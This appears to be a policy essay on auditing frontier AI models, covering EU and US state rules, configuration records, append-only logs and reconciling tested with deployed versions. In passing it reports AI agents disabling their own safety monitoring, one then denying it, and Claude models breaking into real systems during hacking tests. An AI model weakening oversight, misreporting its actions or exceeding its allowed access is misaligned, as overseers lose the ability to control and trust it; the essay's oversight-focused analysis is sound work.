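The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have the model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and a developer can also be fined for giving inaccurate information.

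The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects these dialogues to continue and intensify, and that it reserves its formal powers for when they fail.

Even so, the AI Office used those powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in the EU, found the questions less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties.

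The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but said they included some of the most advanced developers. The Commission sent no request to others because it was already in close contact with them. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

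Virkkunen's account does not mention whether the tested version was the deployed one, although the questions about evaluators' access and monitoring are closely related. The AI Office could ask for this information under its existing powers. It might request the manifest for each version behind a Model Report, then evaluate the public service and compare the results.

Such questions could come up years later. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. A developer could therefore have to show in 2036 what it was serving in 2026.

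### California and New York

Two American states use a trigger worded more like the one in Article 3(23). California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report their catastrophic risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played.

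The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Two companies could therefore make the same change, and only one would have to report it. But outsiders can hold a company to its own criterion if the criterion is specific. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't have to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

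SB 53 is clearer than EU law about tests. Under its definition, giving a third party access to a model primarily to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it. This exception plainly covers a testing laboratory. An arena test might also qualify, but a preview for paying customers probably wouldn't.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same trigger for substantially modified models and also leaves "substantially modified" undefined. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, so a working definition seems more likely to come from that office than from California.

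The state laws and the EU rules would treat Heron 3 differently if its total training passed the American threshold. In the EU it would count as the same model as Heron 2, and the developer would send an updated report to the AI Office. In California the developer would probably have to publish a report, because the large amount of extra training and the large improvement at hacking would likely count as substantial.

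It is less clear whether smaller updates count as new. Both state laws leave open whether changing the system prompt or loosening a filter modifies a model at all. They also do not specify which earlier version an update should be compared with, so a long series of small updates might never require a new report.

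## Keeping records of what was tested, changed and deployed

If the EU's AI Office asked in 2036 which configuration of Heron 2 was in service on a particular day in 2026, the developer could answer only from records it had made at the time. A manifest identifies a configuration, but someone also has to record when and where it ran. In defence, this falls under status accounting, the record-keeping part of configuration management.

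### What defence engineers record

The Department of Defense handbook describes a set of records that grows as the product develops:

- **Concept:** The team records the need for the product and its early requirements. Staff can look up the current revision of each document, who controls it, and whether anyone has approved it.
- **Development:** The team adds drawings, test results, proposed changes, deviations and audit reports. Staff can see the design as it stood on any earlier date, and which tests remain before the next milestone.
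- **Production and deployment:** The team adds the location of every unit by serial number, its delivery and warranty dates, and the modifications installed in it. Staff can work out how to bring any unit to the current configuration, or back to an earlier one.
- **Operation and support:** The same records continue as mechanics repair and modify the units.

The records can also include how people have used a unit, such as an aircraft's take-offs and landings. Most entries are short and refer to documents stored elsewhere.

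PPI's *Configuration Status Accounting Information* reproduces a description of what a US defence contractor may have to supply. The contractor can use its own format, but the content includes a list of the parts in each numbered unit, as delivered and as later changed. It also includes the action items from audits and how the contractor closed them.

According to the handbook, staff should be able to find the as-tested, as-delivered and as-modified configuration of software on any date. NASA suggests recording each item's version, last update, who changed it and what they changed. It also suggests giving each item a stage, such as "under review", "operational" or "superseded".

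### Questions for a model developer

A server running Heron 2 is roughly like a numbered howitzer, so most of the defence questions carry over:

| Question about Heron 2 | Defence equivalent | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which configuration answered this request? | Which parts were in this unit on this date? | The time of each request and the number of the manifest that served it |
| Which evaluations covered that configuration? | Which configuration of the software did the contractor test? | Every test result, filed under the root hash of the system tested |
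| Which approved changes haven't reached every server? | Which units still need this modification? | The servers each change applies to, and the manifest each server now runs |
| What was Heron 2 on March 3? | What was the baseline on this date? | Dated manifests that nobody overwrites |
| Which temporary exceptions are in force? | Which deviations has the buyer approved? | The scope and end date of each exception |

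Suppose a user complains about an answer from 2 p.m. on October 13. The request log shows that the answer came from the configuration in manifest 4,118. The developer last ran the full set of safety tests on manifest 4,102. A program compares the two manifests and finds that only the system prompt and the output filter differ, so the developer checks the change records for those two parts to see what it retested. Without the request log, the developer would have to guess which servers the user had reached.

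The log should have an entry for each request, because a developer may update its servers in the middle of a long conversation. The log doesn't have to include the user's words, so the developer can keep it after deleting the conversation. It also needs little storage. At a billion requests a day, an 8-byte manifest number for each request adds up to 8 gigabytes a day.

### The change record, field by field

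A change record lists what changed and why, who approved it, what the developer retested and where the change was installed. The fields below are adapted from the handbook's forms for engineering changes. The example is an invented update to Heron's biology filter.

| Field | What to enter | Heron's filter update |
|---|---|---|
| Number and title | A label that nobody will reuse | Change 871: retrained biology filter |
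| Proposer and author | Who asked for the change, and who or what made it | Head of the filter team, October 5; an AI agent wrote the code |
| Reason | The problem it should solve | Version 12 blocks 6% of harmless biology questions |
| Exact change | Old and new hashes, or old and new wording | Version 12 (hash 9c41…) becomes version 13 (hash e07b…); the threshold stays the same |
| Other parts affected | Anything that depends on the changed part | The partner cloud uses different chips and needs its own build |
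| Class | Major or minor, and who checked the choice | Class I; the safety testing team agreed |
| Claims affected | Safety claims whose evidence used the old part | The filters block requests for help with biological weapons |
| Retests | Number of trials and results, with the old part's results for comparison | 3,000 harmful requests: none missed. 500 attempts at evasion: 4 succeeded (5 before). 2,000 harmless questions: 40 blocked (120 before) |
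| Decision | Who approved it, when, and on what conditions | The board's chair, October 9 |
| Where it applies | Servers, products and dates | 5,000 company servers on October 12; partner cloud on October 19 |
| Installation | What the servers report, with dates | 4,980 servers on October 12 and the other 20 on October 14; partner cloud still to come |
| How to undo it | The earlier configuration to restore | Manifest 4,117 |

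The record shows that version 13 blocks far fewer harmless questions. The filter may not have become harder to evade, because the difference between 4 and 5 successful evasions in 500 trials could easily be chance. A later auditor can see this only because the record gives the number of trials, which an entry of "passed" would have left out.

The record has separate fields for approval and installation because a change can take days to reach every server after it is approved. Between October 12 and 14, twenty servers were still running the old filter. Under the handbook, the people who install a change must report each installation, and the record should stay open until the last report arrives.

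If the partner cloud then asks to keep version 12 until November, it is asking for a deviation, which needs its own record. On the handbook's form, the contractor explains why it can't comply in time, which units the deviation affects, and what will prevent a repeat. If the same deviation keeps recurring, the handbook advises the buyer to suspect that either the contractor's process needs fixing or the requirement is too strict. Heron's developer could respond by speeding up the partner's updates or by testing and approving both versions.

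### How an append-only log works

A change record is of little use if somebody can quietly rewrite it after an accident. In an *append-only log*, people can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving evidence. The usual method is to include the hash of each entry in the next:

$$h_n = H(\text{entry}_n,\ h_{n-1})$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $h_n$ is the hash stored with entry number $n$. If an engineer edits entry 871 so that it lists no successful evasion attempts, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 872.

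The engineer could recompute every hash from 871 onwards and make the whole log consistent again. To guard against this, the developer sends the latest hash to an outsider each day. An outsider who received the hash of entry 900 before the edit will find that it no longer matches the log. The only entries the engineer can then alter undetected are those made since the last hash was sent. If several outsiders receive hashes, they should compare them, in case the developer keeps two versions of the log.

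The outsiders don't need to read the entries. With a tree of hashes like the one for Heron's weight files, the developer can prove that an entry is in a million-entry log by showing that entry and about 20 hashes.

Like a signature, the log can't guarantee that an entry is true. It preserves an invented test result or a wrong date as reliably as a correct one. Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, links saved changes by hash in much the same way as the log. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a public Git collection of Anthropic's system prompts, in which a program deliberately back-dated each saved change to match the date of the prompt. Willison explains this openly, and the back-dating makes the collection easier to use, but the hashes would be just as valid if the dates were false. Sending hashes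 to an outsider each day helps, because it proves that an entry existed by a certain day.

Auditors also can't tell from the log alone whether it is complete. If someone changes a threshold directly on a server and makes no entry, the chain of hashes stays intact. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an unrecorded change never gets a number. The best remedy is to have the installation software write the entries and block any installation without one. Auditors can then compare running servers with the log to look for changes that bypassed the software.

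### Changes made by AI agents

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while following routine instructions, and that one later denied doing so. A developer therefore needs a record of its agents' changes that doesn't depend on the agents' own reports.

The agent should have no permission to edit the log. The entry for each change it makes should give the agent's model and version, the instruction it was following, its permissions at the time, and the person responsible for it. If the change affects monitoring or filters, someone other than the agent should approve it before it takes effect.

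It also makes sense to have a model other than the one being changed describe the change. Willison had Claude build the software that tracks Anthropic's prompts, but used an OpenAI model to summarise the differences because he was concerned that instructions in Claude's system prompt might affect its summary.

### An unauthorised prompt change at xAI

People also bypass controls. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, an xAI employee changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, video games and other unrelated subjects. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck concluded that someone had written the answer into the bot's instructions,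 because its replies made nearly identical points.

xAI explained the incident late the next day. According to the statement, which VentureBeat published in full, the change broke company policy and had "circumvented" the existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

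VentureBeat points out that xAI didn't explain how the change got past the review, so outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would have stopped it. In an earlier case, in February 2025, Grok's instructions told it to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. Two such changes in about three months suggest that employees could skip the review.

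Publishing the prompts was an improvement, but it depended on someone remembering to do it. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI's explanation quoted a line from the prompt about not being afraid to offend people. Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line wasn't in the published history. Willison called the manual process inadequate and recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. xAI may have forgotten to copy a file rather than hidden the line deliberately. The public history was still useful, because nobody outside xAI could have found the gap without it.

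### What developers publish

Prompt histories are the most detailed public records of changes, but few companies keep them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025 and credited only Anthropic and xAI with publishing the system prompts of their leading products. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. In April 2026, a post collected in Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. It's unclear whether xAI had stopped by then or Willison had not counted it.

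| Record | What a reader can look up | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prompt pages | Dated wording of a core prompt for each model | Prompts for chats with web search; Claude Code's prompt |
| xAI's prompt repository | Wording of prompts for several Grok products, as of November 2025 | At least one line that xAI said was in use in July 2025 |
| OpenAI's release notes | The date of an update and its expected effect on answers | Separate names for the old and new versions of GPT-5.2 Instant |
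| OpenAI's deprecation notices | When a model will shut down and what should replace it | The weights, prompt and filters behind each name |
| Change log in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card | Corrections to the card | Changes to the served system |

Anthropic's *System prompts* says that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, its answer included rules that weren't in the published prompt and attributed them to a separate block of instructions. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic says.

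The reason for a change often isn't public, even when the wording is. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 has a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, and Willison could only guess that recent lawsuits from music publishers had prompted it. According to the automatic summary, Anthropic also dropped rules meant to discourage users from becoming dependent on Claude, such as one against inviting them to continue talking. A change record would show whether Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour without those rules.

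Release notes usually describe the effects of an update. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API that would make answers "more measured and grounded in tone". The model's name stayed the same, so anyone citing a test of it also has to give the date. The month labels OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 in August were clearer.

Deprecation notices are more exact, because customers need time to move to another model. OpenAI gives each model in its API one of three states, "active", "deprecated" or "shutdown", much like NASA's stages. A model's state can differ between products. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but made no change to the API.

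One entry in OpenAI's table of upcoming shutdowns shows why a table of current information can't replace a log. The entry for the image model gpt-image-1-mini gives a notice date of June 2, 2026, and recommends two versions of GPT-Image-2.6 as replacements. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the release of those versions to November 4, so OpenAI must have revised the recommendation after giving notice. The new advice is more useful to customers, but it still appears beside the June date. The dated notice in OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommends gpt-image-2, which is presumably what OpenAI told customers in June.

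## What a full reconciliation would require of frontier developers

A developer with manifests, change records and a request log has what it needs for a *reconciliation*, an item-by-item comparison of the as-tested and as-deployed configurations in which someone explains or corrects every difference. No frontier developer appears to have published such a reconciliation.

### One procedure from test to release

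For Heron 2, a reconciliation would combine the functional and physical audits in eight steps:

1. Before the safety tests begin, the developer signs a manifest of the release candidate and a description of the test environment.
2. Evaluators file every result under the manifest's root hash, and an auditor matches the results to the safety claims.
3. At release, the developer signs a manifest of what it intends to serve and lists every place that will serve it.
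4. Auditors pick running servers without notice, from each region, chip type and partner, and record what each one has loaded.
5. They compare these readings with the latest approved manifest, and then with the last fully tested one.
6. For each difference, the developer restores the tested part, shows that the safety claims still hold, or narrows the claims. Anything it can't settle at once becomes an action item.
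7. The auditors sign the result, state which servers and dates it covers, and add it to the append-only log.
8. They repeat steps 4 to 7 for the affected parts after every Class I change, for each new partner that starts serving the model, and for everything at fixed intervals.

The test environment belongs in step 1 because its description can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A manifest copied from the test plan would have repeated the mistake, so someone has to check the network itself.

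For step 2, Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a machine-readable format for safety claims. Each claim has six fields: identifier, description, metric, score, evidence, and test conditions. The evidence field includes the hash of whatever the evaluators tested, so when a part changes, a program can list every claim that refers to the old hash. Zhao's prototype also blocked releases that broke a safety policy set in advance.

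### Heron 2's ten items

Suppose the auditors inspect Heron 2 on October 26. The developer last ran its full safety tests on manifest 4,102. Since then it has installed the retrained biology filter from change 871, including on the partner's cloud. The auditors find the following:

| Item | Finding | What happens to the safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Match | Evidence that depends only on the seven matching items still applies |
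| Tokenizer | Match | As above |
| Chat template | Match | As above |
| Inference software | Match | As above |
| Sampling defaults | Match | As above |
| Tool permissions | Match | As above |
| Routing rules | Match | As above |
| Input and output filters | Version 13 of the biology filter instead of 12, under change 871 | The claim about biological weapons now depends on the tests in the change record |
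| System prompt | Version 32 instead of 31, with no change record | Claims about how often Heron misbehaves lose their support until someone restores version 31 or tests version 32 |
| Numerical precision | 8 bits on the developer's servers, unknown on the partner's cloud | Claims cover only the developer's own servers for now |

The claim that Heron can't complete a network attack is the best supported. The evaluators tested Heron with good tools and the filters off, so the new filter doesn't affect the claim. The new prompt could matter only if it helps the model with long tasks more than the evaluators' own instructions did.

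The auditors can accept the new biology filter based on its retest, but they should check which manifest the filter team used. If the team tested with prompt version 31, nobody has tested the new filter with the prompt now in use, and changes can cause problems in combination, as in the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

For the system prompt, the auditors first find out what changed and who changed it. The request log shows that version 32 went live on October 12, in the same installation as the filter, so someone may have included it by accident. Restoring version 31 is probably the quickest remedy, because the filter team may already have tested the filter with it. But Heron served two weeks of answers under version 32 without it being tested, so the developer should still test it to learn whether those answers were worse. The developer also needs to find out how the prompt got past the installation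 software, since other changes may have got past it too.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The company then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

The partner supplies hashes of the files its servers load but keeps its loading settings confidential, so the auditors can't tell whether it rounds the weights further. This isn't evidence of a fault, but if the partner handles 20% of Heron's requests, the signed result covers only the other 80%. The developer could negotiate a right to inspect, ask for an attestation, or compare the partner's answers with its own. It could also run the safety tests at the lowest precision the partner might plausibly use, since the exact setting matters much less if the claims hold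 at that precision too.

A defence buyer would give this audit contingent approval until the action items are completed. The auditors could now sign a narrower statement that covers the network-attack claim on the developer's own servers.

### What the auditors need to see

To carry out the procedure, the auditors need access to:

- both manifests, the change log, and the request log without users' words;
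- the original test records, including failed and abandoned runs;
- any running server they choose, with permission to read but not alter it, and the complete prompt that reaches the model;
- the program that compresses the weights, so that they can run it again on the company's machines;
- the engineers who made and approved the changes; and
- the partners' servers, on the same terms.

Summaries can't replace the original records. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The error was small, but the survey was also small and the company's argument relied on it.

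Just preparing records for an outsider can expose gaps. Anthropic's first search for the hacking incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August 2026, the company noticed a set it had missed, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

The auditors don't need a copy of the weights, because they can compare hashes. They also don't need users' conversations or the training data. The most sensitive material they have to read is probably the system prompt and the filter settings, which would help someone trying to evade the safeguards.

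*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to protect such material. Under *tiered access*, only the few auditors who need a secret see it. In a *clean room*, auditors read it on a machine they can't copy from, and the company checks any notes they take out. The company can also make access expire after a set time or limit the number of queries. For Heron, most of the team could work with hashes alone, while one or two people read the prompt and filter settings in a clean room.

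The company may still want to remove secrets from the published findings. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sensibly gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. A reviewer with both versions can judge whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far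 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

METR read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was low, but someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

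The reviewers did not check configuration identity. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report, so they did not compare running servers with a tested version and had to rely on Anthropic's account of which model each test used. This is a limitation because an argument from limited capability applies only to particular weights. The misalignment section mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one known only as "Model 2". The public can't tell from those names whether a later product uses Model 2's weights.

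METR already tracks which version of a document it reviews. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage, and promised another if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinions. It could track model versions in the same way if Anthropic gave a root hash with each test result.

METR published two more assessments on November 5, after an engagement with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that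 METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A configuration audit should lose less to redaction, because the auditors can publish "nine items match and one doesn't" without revealing what the items contain.

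### Who should do the audit

Four kinds of auditor could do this work, with different strengths:

| Auditor | Independence | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Reports to the board, but works for the company | Knows the company's systems; may need help with AI testing | Potentially everything |
| Outside auditor | Works elsewhere, but the company chooses it and may control publication | Can specialise and compare companies | Whatever the contract allows |
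| Resident evaluator | Works elsewhere, but relies on the company's continued consent | Can learn the systems over months | Close to an employee's |
| Regulator | Doesn't need the company's consent | Has to compete with AI companies for specialists | Can compel answers, but may depend on formal requests |

Internal audit is a standard function in banks and listed companies. Its staff check the organisation's controls and report directly to the board, so the managers they examine can't simply overrule them. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, and rate model audits as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date. System audits cost less, partly because they use ordinary computing and security skills.

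Most of a reconciliation is system auditing, so a developer could hire experienced IT auditors for that work and save its scarce AI specialists for judging the tests. *MIL-HDBK-61A* similarly advises choosing an audit team to suit the subjects it has to certify. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists.

Resident evaluators are a newer idea in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving a team of outsiders continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both training processes and finished models. Comparing the tested configuration with the served one would fit this role, though Amodei doesn't mention it.

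Anthropic has since begun embedding outside evaluators. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in Japanese, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that the company gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, with company computers and office space, and no longer has a veto over the publication of their risk analysis. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a US law on frontier AI have five elements, including embedded evaluators and a separate element for testing and auditing.

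*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has social ties to AI companies' staff and works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

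The objection about authority is correct and applies to every voluntary arrangement. The objection about independence also has some merit, although METR's criticism of the Risk Report suggests that METR can reach unwelcome conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Staffing is less of a problem for a reconciliation than for judging whether a model is safe, because software can do much of the comparing.

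The best arrangement is probably for an internal team to compare every server with the manifest, and for resident evaluators to repeat a random part of that work and publish any disagreement. A regulator could step in if the company ended the evaluators' access. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Under this arrangement, the industry would do most of the checking but couldn't choose to stop.

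### Objections

Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of one major model release about every 110 days, and smaller changes are far more frequent. METR's November assessment took more than eleven weeks. A reconciliation that took as long would leave only about a month before the next major release, and prompts would have changed many times by the time it finished.

Zhao makes a similar complaint about traditional certification, which can take years, and suggests automatic checks for each release. Heron's installation software could run these checks, leaving people free to do the full audit at a major release and review differences that require judgement.

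Automatic checks are only as reliable as their rules for combining evidence. In Zhao's example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, and Zhao calls it conservative to give the pair the lower score. But if the scores are the shares of attacks each model withstands, and the pair fails whenever either model does, the pair might withstand only 40% of attacks. Heron's developer would therefore have to test important combinations directly.

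Under constant A/B testing, users may not all reach the same system at any given moment. Ten simultaneous experiments, each with an old and a new version of some part, can produce 1,024 configurations, and no developer could run its full safety tests on all of them.

The request log deals with the second problem. The first depends mostly on how the developer designs its experiments. If each experiment gives its new version to a random half of users, about 99% of users get at least two new versions together, compared with about 0.4% if each experiment reaches only 1% of users. The developer could test each new version with the standard configuration, keep the experiments small, and never let two experiments on safety-relevant parts overlap. The drawback is that product teams would get their results more slowly.

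No one has published a figure for the work needed to reconcile a frontier model, but METR's work gives a rough sense of scale. Its November assessment took about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. METR also reports that one employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and that two people, one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring. Both projects found new vulnerabilities.

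These projects show that a few outsiders can examine important systems at a frontier company in weeks, but none was a configuration audit, so their figures can't be turned into a budget for one. The first reconciliation would probably cost much more than later ones, because the developer would have to build the manifests and logs. A company that already keeps good records might need little new software.

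**Security exposure.** An attacker might bribe or hack anyone who can read a server. The auditors' organisation can also be a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, and that attackers later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident.

A complete list of servers, prompts and filter settings would be valuable to an attacker, so the auditors shouldn't keep all of it in one place outside the company. They can reduce the risk of a leak by working on the company's computers, as METR's resident staff do, and taking away only hashes and findings. The audit might also improve security, since it would find servers that the company had forgotten.

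A perfect match to a poorly tested model proves very little, but a signature may give false assurance. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". AI companies rarely make standard claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

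This is a serious objection to certifying that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to checking which model produced a score, because that question has a definite answer. Still, many people would read "Heron 2 passed its audit" as a statement about safety, so the signed result should give the two findings separately, for example: "The served weights match the tested weights. The tests don't establish that the model is honest." The auditors need the right to publish the second sentence if the developer advertises only the first.

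### What is possible now

A developer could start most of this without new technology or anyone's permission. It could sign its manifests, file test results under root hashes, keep an append-only log, publish the root hash of the tested configuration in the system card and ask its internal auditors to compare the configurations. Audit rights at partner clouds, however, would require new contracts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so all four have already accepted some outside examination of their internal use of AI.

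Verifiers need new technology mainly when they can't enter the building or don't trust the developer's software. Attestation and cryptographic proofs could help, but they can't yet cover every part of a large commercial service. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that most methods for verifying a treaty needed years of research, but that more access, such as physical inspections, could often substitute for them. They also expected interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for many kinds of claim. For Heron, an engineer who knows about an unrecorded prompt change might be more useful to the verifier than a new chip.

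Legal powers are needed to guarantee access when a developer or its partners would rather refuse. A law could give auditors the right to inspect partner clouds, stop developers from dismissing auditors over unwelcome findings, and set rules on conflicts of interest. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and access to models. In the United States, Amodei's proposal is still an outline. If Congress takes it up, the audit provisions should require a comparison with the system in service. Otherwise, a developer could comply by having auditors examine a version it no longer serves.
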